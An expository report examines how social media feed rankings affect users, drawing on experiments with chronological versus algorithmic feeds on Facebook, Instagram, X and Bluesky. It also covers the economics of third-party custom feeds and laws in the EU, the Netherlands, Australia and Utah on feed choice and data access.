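Critics of recommenders often propose a return to showing the newest posts first. The largest test of this took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta worked with academic researchers. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes the experiment, which included more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. Some of them were given chronological feeds for about three months. These people spent much less time on the services and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party didn't change detectably.

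The finding about untrustworthy sources may make Facebook's algorithm look better than it normally is. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that did more than usual to limit misinformation.

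The null result on attitudes also left open whether the algorithm had already had its effect before anyone switched it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active American users of X (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed.

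For people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, about 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For people who had been on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with, how hostile they were to the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change.

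Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, and a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. So a ranking model can change a user's candidate pool for years. Switching to newest-first doesn't give a user the feed she would have had without the algorithm, and neither does an outside ranker that starts from her follows.

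However, the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who began on the chronological feed had switched away from the default, and they may be easier to influence than those who began on the algorithmic one. X has also replaced its ranking system since 2023.

There is still a good case for algorithmic feeds. People used them more in both the Meta and X experiments, although more use doesn't necessarily mean more benefit. The stronger argument is that newest-first is also a ranking rule, and it favors whoever posts most. Suppose a user follows 200 accounts, of which ten post 30 times a day and the rest post once. The ten write 300 of the day's 490 posts. If she reads the newest 35 when she opens the app, about 21 will come from those ten accounts, and she has only a 7% chance of seeing any particular post from a quieter friend. The algorithm behind Bluesky's diversified feed corrected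 for this, at least for political posts.

The chronological feed has advantages. A company can't quietly retune it, and on Bluesky it gave readers a mix of posts close to what people were posting. Someone who follows a few dozen people and reads everything they post doesn't need a ranking.

Another option is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about posts from their algorithmic feeds and posts that a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm favored angry posts and attacks on the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Stray and colleagues found that the recommended political posts left users feeling angry or sad. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also leave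 people with posts mostly from their own side, so people's answers, like their clicks, have biases.

### Why feeds change more than people do

A new ranking reliably changes what people see, often by a third or more. Its effect on how long they stay ranges from a few seconds a day, when an extension rearranges the feed, to a large drop, when the algorithm is removed. Some rankers that target hostile or constructive posts have shifted people's feelings about the other party by 1 to 3 points out of 100, but switching to a chronological feed hasn't. Stray and colleagues found a small rise in general trust in other people, but no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

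One reason is that most people see little of the worst material. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that average exposure to problematic content is low, and that critics are wrong to hold algorithms largely responsible for it. Piccardi and colleagues selected participants who saw political posts, yet removing nine in ten hostile posts changed less than a tenth of the feed. Another reason is that the extensions did not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens.

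Small effects can still matter across a large population. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly single sessions, which moved feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees. That is more than three times the effect of their rankers. But the effect of those attempts may fade, while a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely for all its users.

The evidence on whether users are better off is much more limited. Brady and colleagues found somewhat more enjoyment with one alternative feed, and Stray and colleagues found slightly worse experiences with theirs. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people recognized a feed ranked by their own values, but didn't test whether they were happier after using it for a month.

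A new ranker can also have no average effect and still be worth offering as a choice. Suppose it makes half of users better off by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half worse off by the same amount. In a randomized experiment, the average effect would be zero. If people could choose and chose well, only the half who benefit would switch, and the average gain across all users would be 0.1 standard deviations. The experiments above tested one ranker at a time on people who hadn't chosen it, so a small average effect doesn't show that a choice of rankers would be worth little.

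### Which tests needed the owner's consent

Outsiders could run most of these experiments because they had some way to change a feed themselves.

| Experiment | People | Length | How the feed changed | Owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 40,000 | About three months | Meta changed it | Needed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Users switched tabs in X | Not needed, but X had to offer both tabs |
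| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Ten days | Browser extension on X | Not needed |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Six months | Browser extension on three platforms | Not needed |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 | Eight weeks | Custom feeds on Bluesky | Not needed |

Meta's cooperation let researchers run large experiments that reached people's phones, which no browser extension could do. However, Meta controlled the ranking they used as the baseline. Gauthier and colleagues were independent of X, but they could test only the two feeds X provided and couldn't alter the algorithm to find out which part of it changed opinions.

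Extensions let researchers test their own rankers, but they have practical drawbacks. Piccardi and colleagues' extension added about three seconds to a feed's first load. More than 17,000 people installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. A platform's owner can also try to stop such research, as Facebook did with researchers at New York University.

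On Bluesky, Brady and colleagues did not need a partnership with the company, though its developers had agreed to advertise the study. They collected about 20 million public posts and built all three rankings themselves, so they could analyze the parts of each one. They found that popular posts from outside people's networks accounted for more of the toxicity. A drawback was that the network was changing quickly. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024 as people left X, and those who had joined since September expressed more outrage than earlier users, which may partly explain why the feeds grew angrier after the election.

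## Whether users choose, and who pays for the alternatives

In most re-ranking experiments, researchers decided which feed each person got. Ordinary users have to hear about an alternative, judge whether it is better and keep using it, and somebody has to pay to run it. Any of these steps can fail even on a network that gives outsiders all the access they want.

### Telling a better ranking from a worse one

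Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people recognize the recommender that serves them better. In an online experiment, 298 participants chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with various probabilities. Lotteries are a convenient substitute for products because a researcher can use a single question about risk to estimate which ones a person prefers.

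For each list, an algorithm picked and ranked ten of 20 lotteries. One algorithm used only the participant's estimated preferences. The other also favored lotteries that cost the platform less, as a shop might favor products with high margins. Participants spent ten rounds with each and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". With the algorithm that also considered the platform's costs, they chose lotteries worth 72 cents less on average, a loss of about 13%.

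Each participant then got $1 to spend on changing the odds of having one algorithm or the other for ten more rounds. The odds started at 50-50, and moving them by one percentage point cost two cents. Of the 298 participants, 150 paid to raise their odds of getting the better algorithm, 88 paid to raise their odds of getting the worse one, and 60 paid nothing. If everyone who paid had received the algorithm they favored, and those who paid nothing had split evenly, about 60% would have ended up with the better one, compared with 50% under random assignment.

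Some of the 88 may have had good reasons. Even when the algorithm was designed to suit them, participants on average chose the third lottery on the list rather than the first, so the question about risk probably didn't capture all of their preferences.

Schleef puts more weight on the finding that participants paid only 15 cents more for each extra dollar they stood to gain from the better algorithm, and reads it as a sign that people underestimate the benefit. This is hard to accept because spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the chosen algorithm by only 50 percentage points. That made financial sense only for someone who expected to gain more than $2 from the better algorithm. The average gain was 72 cents, and most participants would have done best to keep their dollar. People's choice of algorithm is more informative. They learned something from ten rounds, but 37%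 of those who paid chose the worse one.

A feed is harder to judge than a list of lotteries, because posts don't come with stated odds. But users of a real feed have months to form an opinion and can ask their friends.

### Who switches when switching is easy

MovieLens, a non-commercial film site at the University of Minnesota, gave its users a choice of recommendation algorithm. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues followed 3,005 existing users who visited a redesigned version of the site between November 2014 and March 2015. The site randomly gave each user one of three algorithms, told them they could change it, and put the control in the bar at the top of the page. The options had names from role-playing games, such as Wizard and Warrior, and very brief descriptions.

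About 25% of users (748) switched algorithms at least once. They typically made their first switch within ten minutes and switched three times in total, enough to try the alternatives and return to a favorite. After their first session, 44% of switchers never used the control again. In the end, 539 people, or 18% of everyone in the study, settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with.

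The other three-quarters kept the algorithm that the site had randomly assigned them. They were mostly established users, with a median account age of four and a half years. Some were presumably content with their algorithm, because people who started with the non-personalized one were the most likely to try another. The default mainly affected whether people tried alternatives, since it made no difference to the final choice of those who did.

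X offers a rough comparison, since the services are very different. Before Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 24% of participants used X's chronological tab instead of the algorithmic default. A sizable minority seems to use an alternative when it is one tap away in the same app. Their choice may help the majority too, if Steinhardt is right that a credible chance of losing users disciplines a platform.

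### What people have built on Bluesky

Bluesky provides the largest test of outside ranking so far. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 people in January 2026 and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Bluesky publishes no record of who reads or pins a feed, so they counted the people who had liked a feed as its subscribers.

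About 39,000 of the feeds had no likes at all. The table covers the 49,069 that had at least one.

| People who liked the feed | Share of feeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

These feeds had a median of 3 likes, and the most popular had 50,757. Only about a fifth of all 88,302 feeds had anyone who had both liked the feed and reacted to a recent post in it.

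Likes understate how many people read the feeds. The feed-building service Graze reported in *Better, Together* (2026) that it had sent 41 billion posts to 12 million people in 21 months. That number of people is about nine times the 1.3 million likes that Zhou and colleagues counted across all feeds, although it may include people who opened a feed only once. A feed with three likes isn't necessarily a failure, because several creators made feeds for themselves and only later realized that other people could use them.

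Most of these feeds are simple. Of the 24 creators, 21 had used a tool such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator, and 23 selected posts by keywords or hashtags, sometimes with a list of approved accounts. Only one ran a personalized ranking. An earlier study found that SkyFeed alone hosted 85% of Bluesky's feeds in 2024. Zhou and colleagues tried to sort all the feeds by method with a language model, but too many had no description or recent posts, so they can't say exactly how many depend on keywords, though earlier large studies also found that keyword feeds dominate.

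Some creators struggled even with keywords, which the tools match using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. A few who had got one working were afraid to change it. Only three of the 24 had built their own systems, including one whose feed served a million people at once during major events. This qualifies the case for openness, because free access to every post has led to tens of thousands of topic filters, which are useful but not much different from following a hashtag, and few serious rivals to the company's ranking.

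Feed creators' work is mostly unpaid. Some set up a feed and leave it alone. Others run it as a community, welcoming newcomers and removing spam, and one compared the job to being a librarian who makes sure people aren't yelling. Posts in feeds whose creators also post there drew a median of about 12 reactions each, compared with 1.6 in other feeds. The creators' effort may explain the difference, but people who post a lot may also just have more followers.

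### Defaults, placement and one-tap adding

A Bluesky user can try a custom feed in seconds and pin it as a tab in the app, which is a large part of why For You could find so many readers. But this helps only people who know custom feeds exist. Zhou and colleagues found that Bluesky doesn't feature them prominently when people sign up or in the main parts of the app. Seven creators said the company should do more to help people find feeds. One complained that the app's own list still showed the top feeds of two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Feeds at the top of such a list get the new likes, which keeps them there. Another creator replied to every post they could find about their favorite subject and sent thousands of messages about feeds, but admitted that this was "not a sustainable strategy".

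On MovieLens, every user got a message about the choice of algorithms, and 18% ended up with a different one. By a rough calculation, if only one in five had known about the choice and those users had behaved the same way, less than 4% of all users would have ended up with an alternative.

The one in five is hypothetical, but the result is close to what the best-known outside feeds achieve. For You and MySky together had roughly 132,000 daily users in 2026, or at most about 4% of the 3 million people who opened Bluesky's mobile app on an average day in July. Other custom feeds add to this, but most of Bluesky's users probably read what the company shows them.

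Zhou and colleagues suggest that the company could recommend feeds to people according to their interests, but they note that whoever ranks the feeds would influence which ones people find. Better tools for making feeds don't solve this problem. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* welcomes that Attie lets people without technical skills make a feed, but more feeds also mean more competition for the same few places in a list.

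### Advertising, subscriptions and grants

Openness makes it harder to charge for a feed. *Atmosphere の経済* (Nighthaven, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's survey of the businesses built on Bluesky's protocol, explains that anyone can read the posts, so a paywall around them achieves little, and that users can move to another app or feed without losing their friends. That leaves businesses selling mostly convenience, hosting, private material and introductions to customers.

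Graze chose to make money from advertising. It raised $1 million from investors in 2025, according to GeekWire. Feed creators set their own prices and keep 70% of the ad revenue. MediaPost's *Are Bluesky Feeds The Future Of Decentralized Media Advertising?* reported at the 2025 launch that advertisers paid about $1 for every 1,000 times an ad appeared, and that about 200 of Graze's 4,500 feeds carried ads.

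Ad revenue would cover the costs of a cheap feed but not an expensive one. Suppose a reader sees 100 posts a day and 2% of them are ads. Those 60 ads a month would bring in 6 cents, of which the creator would keep 4.2 cents. For You costs about 0.04 cents a month per daily user, so ads would cover its costs about 100 times over. MySky would lose money, since it costs 10 cents a user if its bill is $6,000 a month. Twitter took in about $2 a month per daily user in 2021, so an ad-funded outsider would have a small fraction of a big platform's budget.

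One of Bluesky's largest news feeds runs ads on about 2% of its posts. Its creator told Zhou and colleagues that they had earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year and donated about half to developers working on the protocol. The creator approves every ad personally, and each carries a hashtag that readers can mute to hide ads.

Many other creators refused ads, particularly on feeds of other people's artwork. One pointed out that if a feed only matches hashtags, "people will just build the same feed themselves, ad-free." This competition protects readers from the heavy advertising a closed platform can impose, but also makes it almost impossible to earn a living from a simple feed. Others thought people who run feeds deserve a few dollars for their work, especially when the advertisers are independent authors and artists paying $20 at a time.

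Graze also tested ads itself, raising money for American public broadcasting after Congress cut federal funding for it in July 2025. Graze's *Less is more!* claims that money spent on these ads, which didn't target individuals, went three times as far on Bluesky as it would have on any other social platform. Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users were probably unusually sympathetic to that cause, so other advertisers may not get the same results.

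SkyFeed does not accept advertising. Nighthaven reports that SkyFeed serves more than 75,000 feeds for about €1,000 a month, with donations covering €200 and its developer paying the rest. In August 2026 it introduced a €5 monthly plan, which would need 160 subscribers to cover the remaining €800. Bluesky Feed Creator also sells a subscription for advanced features, and after every 100 posts it inserts an ad for itself that creators can't remove. Graze lets creators sell access to private feeds through Patreon, a membership site, according to FediForum's *graze.social*.

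The company behind Bluesky has raised $123 million from investors, but its grants to developers have been tiny. By Nighthaven's count, the grant program gave $4,800 to eight projects before it stopped taking applications in 2025. The company had little income of its own to share. It sold web addresses and T-shirts, and one T-shirt design mocking Zuckerberg brought in more money in a day than web addresses had in two years.

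That may change. Bluesky's chief executive, Toni Schneider, has said that the company plans to take a commission when a reader it sends to a newsletter subscribes. Anyone else on the network who sent the reader there would get a share, which could reward feeds that help people find good writing. EconoTimes' *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads* reported in October 2026 that the company was also planning payment tools to help fund services others build on the network. If these plans work, outside feeds will have a better source of income, though they will depend on the company for it.

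Graze was the only one of these businesses for which Nighthaven could confirm a profit, but Flipboard, which makes an app for reading news and posts from many sources, bought it in August 2026. Graze said its small team had spent too much time on everything a company needs besides its product. Flipboard also has a reading app, Surf, which shows feeds from Bluesky, Mastodon, Threads and elsewhere; Graze had no reading app. Mercury's *How Graze Social's Devin Gaffney wants to build a better internet* quotes Graze's co-founder comparing platforms to a power company, whose technicians "do not get to say what lamp you can use". One company now supplies many of the feeds, but creators can still rebuild theirs with another tool.

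### Why competition doesn't fully align platforms with users

Competition may not force every service to offer the best recommendations it can, even if the alternatives have money and people know about them and judge them perfectly. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) shows this mathematically. The reason is that recommendations depend on data as well as on the algorithm.

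In this model, two platforms each choose a learning algorithm, and each user then permanently joins one platform. The platforms care only about how many users they have. An outcome is stable if no platform or user can gain by changing only its own choice. With a single user, competition works perfectly because the user joins the platform with the better algorithm.

With many users, it matters who holds the data. Suppose first that each platform keeps its data to itself, and that recommendations have these hypothetical values for each user:

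| Platform | With 1 user | With 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Established, weaker algorithm | 4 | 7 |
| New, better algorithm | 6 | 10 |

All 100 users are on the established platform, and each gets a value of 7 from its recommendations. Anyone who moves alone gets 6, because the new platform has only her data to learn from, so nobody moves. If they all moved together, each would get 10. The established platform has no need to improve, because it would start to lose users only if the value of its recommendations fell below 6.

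Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, the value users get can settle anywhere between what the best algorithm could do for a lone user (6 here) and what it could do with everyone's data (10). A platform that enters the market first can keep its users at the bottom of that range through the same data-based network effect that favors a network owner's filter over a newcomer's.

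Sharing the data removes the established platform's advantage but creates another problem. To find out whether an unfamiliar kind of video is any good, a platform has to show it to somebody. Suppose three users are on platforms that share all their data, and each user who watches untested videos loses 1 point on average, because most of them disappoint. What the platforms learn then improves everyone's later recommendations, by an amount that grows more slowly with each extra tester:

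| Users who test new videos | Later gain for every user | Net result for a tester | Net result for a non-tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | (none) |

The group does best if all three users test, since each then gets 1.5. But any of them can get 2.0 by moving to a platform that reads the shared data and never shows its own users anything untested. Once one has left, a second gains by following, getting 1.2 instead of 1.0. The last tester stays, because 0.2 is better than nothing. The average is then 0.87, more than the 0.2 a lone user would get but well below 1.5.

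In the full model, both platforms foresee this and choose algorithms that test too little, since a platform that tested enough would lose its users to the other. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' main example, users do better with shared data than in the worst outcome with separate data, but not as well as in the best one. Shared data therefore protects users well against an entrenched owner, but it doesn't guarantee the best feed.

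Something similar could happen on Bluesky. The For You feed can recommend a post only after somebody has found and liked it. An outside developer who competes for readers has less reason than X to boost little-seen posts, because all other feeds can learn from the resulting likes without boosting those posts themselves.

The model overestimates users by assuming that they always know which platform is better for them, when Schleef's participants often didn't. It also restricts them too much by assuming that they commit to one platform. People on Bluesky can pin several feeds and drop the ones they dislike, so a new feed can attract readers without persuading anyone to give up the old one.

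### Whether people would choose worse or narrower feeds

The MovieLens results are mildly reassuring about a common objection to offering a choice, that people would pick feeds that flatter them or show them only what they already like. Among people who switched, the largest group settled on the algorithm that best predicted users' ratings, with another personalized algorithm close behind. The favorite also recommended less popular films than the others. Variety within each list differed only slightly between algorithms. Ekstrand and colleagues could not show that people chose the algorithm because it recommended less familiar films, but people who had tried the alternatives clearly did not all move toward the most popular films.

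Their earlier work found the opposite when people judged a single list of ten films, because unfamiliar titles put them off. People may therefore prefer familiar items at first and come to value discovery with longer use. If so, a service should let people use a new feed for a while before asking them to decide.

Films are a much safer subject than politics, and an algorithm can recommend obscure films that all resemble one another. The evidence from Bluesky is thinner. Two of the three interviewed creators whose feeds had more than 10,000 likes run news feeds, one limited to verified news organizations and the other devoted to good journalism. Neither looks like a retreat from reality. But three feeds are a tiny sample, and Zhou and colleagues interviewed creators, not readers, and didn't measure what a reader with several feeds sees in total. A gardening feed is narrow by design, and it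 matters a great deal whether someone reads it alongside the news or instead of it.

Users who can't choose their feed still get one that favors some posts over others. X's default algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, and Brady and colleagues' imitation of an engagement feed showed more outrage than a chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that some people would probably use a choice of feeds to hear only from their own side, as some already do by choosing whom to follow. How common this would be is still unknown.

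The more immediate danger may be that a good feed turns bad after people have chosen it. One creator converted a joke feed overnight into a feed about trans rights while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that somebody could quietly buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda. If people on Bluesky behave like those on MovieLens, who mostly chose early and stuck with their choice, many won't check whether their feed has changed.

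Publishing a feed's rules would let readers see when the rules change, but spammers would also learn which keywords to put in their posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of the posts a feed includes and leaves out, so they can judge the result without seeing the exact rules.

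## Laws that require transparency, choice or access

Lawmakers can require what platform owners won't offer voluntarily. So far they have mostly made owners explain their ranking or provide a second feed that they also run. A few laws and bills would go further by making owners share posts or connect to other services, which is closer to what an outside ranker needs.

### Europe's duties to explain and offer a choice

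Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, applies to every platform that uses a recommender, unless the owner is a small firm (fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover). The terms of service must explain in plain language which criteria most affect what users see, and why. If the platform has several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch at any time, with a control they can easily reach from the feed.

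Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict what someone likes or will do. The first of these services had to comply in August 2023, and Article 27 has applied to smaller platforms since February 2024. The European Commission can fine the largest services up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

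Both duties leave platform owners a lot of discretion. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to publish its formula, so a few paragraphs listing the main signals are probably enough. X's August 2026 release, which included its actual weights, went much further. A feed without profiling doesn't have to show the newest posts first. TikTok said in 2023 that its version would show Europeans popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Europe gives users the right to switch but doesn't require platforms to tell them about it, as The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out.

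### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but Meta made them hard to use. *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says that Meta hid these feeds behind a logo. People who found them lost direct access to features such as private messages, and the app went back to Meta's preferred feed whenever they reopened it.

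Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, asked Meta to respect users' choice of feed. When talks failed, it sued in September 2025 and requested an urgent ruling because the Netherlands was holding elections on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that choosing a feed takes a deliberate act, so a user who merely reopens the app or moves to another section hasn't decided to switch back. The judges also held that making users choose again every time wears them down, contrary to the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

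The court ordered Meta to remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling, even after the user closes the app. Meta also had to make that choice easy to reach on the home page of Instagram's Android app, on Facebook's home page and in the Reels sections of both services. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It also argued that the order should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away. Fabbri points out that, under these two arguments together, Meta would never have had to comply. The courts extended the deadline to the end of December, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

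In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court thought the old limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply, since the daily penalties would have stopped after 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta takes in more than €10 million in an hour, so the publicity and the risk of similar cases elsewhere may matter more to it than the penalty.

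The victory has limits. The appeal judges accepted that a small arrow next to "For You" makes it clear enough that there is a menu. They didn't rule on the features missing from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom hadn't based a claim on that complaint. The orders apply only in the Netherlands, although courts in other EU countries would be interpreting the same law.

The case isn't over. Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA, but only for this appeal, and it plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, where a win could bring back the old design. Meta maintains that European regulators, not national courts, should decide the matter. But by late July, according to Fabbri, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

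### Australia's required choice

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026. The broad law requires online services to reduce the risk of harm and platforms to let users turn algorithms off (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Under the feed policy, which the government calls "My Feed, My Way", platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed with personalized recommendations or opt out of them (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026, *My feed, My Way*).

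Under this rule, the algorithm stays on for anyone who wants it, so the feed isn't chronological by default. A campaign called Fix Our Feeds had proposed a stricter rule that would keep the algorithm off until a user opted in. The communications minister, Anika Wells, ruled that out, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*. The order of posts in the alternative feed is undecided. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that choosing to see only followed accounts determines who supplies the posts but not how the platform sorts them. If the government requires newest-first order, the results will probably be mixed, since a chronological feed in Meta's 2020 experiment showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

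The required notification is the main improvement on the European law, because many people don't know about the controls they already have. Liu and colleagues found this when they asked Americans about YouTube's "Not interested" button. A lasting default also addresses the problem that Bits of Freedom took to court.

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a September draft that parliament later amended, lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools". Platforms do not have to change their feeds yet. The government is still consulting on the rules for feeds, and the main duties should start in late 2027, about a year after the bill becomes law. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above A$2.184 billion, 5% of that turnover.

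A similar bill in Congress, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, would make large American platforms offer a version of their feeds that uses no data about the user except what they knowingly provided for that purpose. Senators first introduced it in 2019, but Congress has not passed it.

### Why outsiders gain nothing from these laws

The Amsterdam courts' orders do not require Meta to let outside developers read posts. Users in Amsterdam can now choose a feed without profiling and keep it, but Meta's software still collects, ranks and displays the posts. They can choose between Meta's personalized and unpersonalized rankings, but not a personalized ranking by anyone else.

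An explanation of the platform owner's ranking may help a developer understand it, but doesn't give the developer any content to rank. The option without profiling is another feed from the same owner, and it can't use the personal data that lets a recommender tailor a feed to each reader. A saved setting only determines which of the owner's feeds appears first.

Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, and sometimes to internal data, for studying risks to society. Researchers cannot use this access to run a feed for the public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

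In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz, of the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, argues that the Commission should use existing law to promote outside recommenders. It should read Article 27 of the DSA as encouraging platforms to offer a choice of them alongside their own, and could also recommend this as a way to reduce the risks of engagement-based ranking. Szymielewicz concedes that the DSA doesn't explicitly mention third-party ranking. Article 27 gives users a right to choose among the options a platform has, so a court would probably hesitate to read it as requiring platforms to admit other companies' rankers.

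Australia's draft might leave a future minister more room to require a menu that includes outside feeds. It defines a user empowerment tool as one that lets people manage how a service's design features work for them, including what kind of content it recommends. The government hasn't proposed such a requirement, though the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, has urged the country to look beyond an off switch and pointed to Bluesky's custom feeds.

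The Dutch ruling will become more useful if owners ever have to admit outside feeds. Without such a rule, an owner could reset users to its own feed at every visit, and a rival feed would pose little threat.

### Europe's interoperability duty

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that binds "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates service by service. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to exchange messages, free of charge, with any smaller provider that asks. For Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, this requirement has covered messages between two people since March 2024 and group chats since September 2025, and calls are due by September 2027. In November 2025 Meta announced WhatsApp's first two partners, the small services BirdyChat and Haiket.

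Article 7 covers private messages, which nobody ranks, so as it stands it doesn't affect feeds. Extending it to social networks would let a user of a small network follow her friends on Instagram. The small network would receive their posts and could put them in whatever order it liked. This would resemble the link between Threads and Mastodon, except that Meta couldn't limit or end it at will. Like a Mastodon server, the small network would mostly receive posts from accounts its own users follow, so it would have few posts from strangers to recommend.

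The DMA requires the Commission to consider this extension in its regular reviews, the first of which was due in May 2026. Panoptykon asked for the extension and also wants users of dominant platforms to be able to replace core parts of the service, including the ranking, with independent ones. Outside providers could then change what users see as well as access the platform's data. Either change needs new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states, and in late 2026 Article 7 still covers only messaging.

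Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act already applies to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. It gives users, and companies they authorize, free and continuous access to the data they provide or generate on the service. An outside ranker could use it to learn what a user has liked on Instagram, but not to get posts by the user's friends.

The Digital Fairness Act may fill part of the gap. The Commission planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2026 as a consumer law against manipulative design and unfair personalization. Even if the proposal arrives on time, it will not bind anyone until the Parliament and the member states approve it. Szymielewicz wants the act to include a right to use any software to connect to a platform. That right would keep platform owners from shutting out apps like Tweetbot and Apollo, and browser extensions that re-rank a feed.

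### Utah's Digital Choice Act

The most ambitious access law for social networks is the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026. Supporters at Harvard's Ash Center present it as a way out of the "walled gardens" that make platforms hard to leave, and note that it passed the state's House by 64 votes to 1.

The act covers social media services of any size with users in Utah, except those of tax-exempt religious organizations. Each company must run an interface that uses an open protocol, free of license fees and patents. Through it, users can share their data between services and, if a user agrees, outsiders can read her posts and learn about new ones. The data includes her "social graph", meaning her connections, posts, comments and reactions. A company may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use.

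The act doesn't require a company to share its ranking system or anything it has inferred about a user. This matters little to an outside ranker, since Bluesky's For You feed works without the company's ranking model. The consent rule is a much bigger obstacle because a feed consists of other people's posts.

Suppose a user in Salt Lake City follows 200 accounts, 20 of which belong to people in Utah, and half of those 20 agree to share their posts. An outside service then has a right to the posts of ten accounts. The other 180 people live outside Utah, so the act gives them no right to share through the interface. The act therefore helps her publish on two networks at once much more than it helps anyone rank what she reads. A company might offer the interface to everyone because that is simpler, but the act doesn't require it.

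The Utah Legislature has already rewritten the act, with effect from 1 July 2027. *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) lets users choose which parts of their data to transfer and requires other people's consent before their comments or interactions are included. Companies will have to provide copies of data within five business days. But the amendments drop other people's responses from the definition of a user's social graph. They also remove a company's duty to offer other social media companies interfaces equivalent to those it builds for its own services. That duty would have been valuable, because an owner gives its own apps much better access than it usually gives outsiders.

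In March 2026, John D. Johnson proposed a substitute version of *Data Sharing Amendments* that would have repealed the act, but the legislature passed a milder text.

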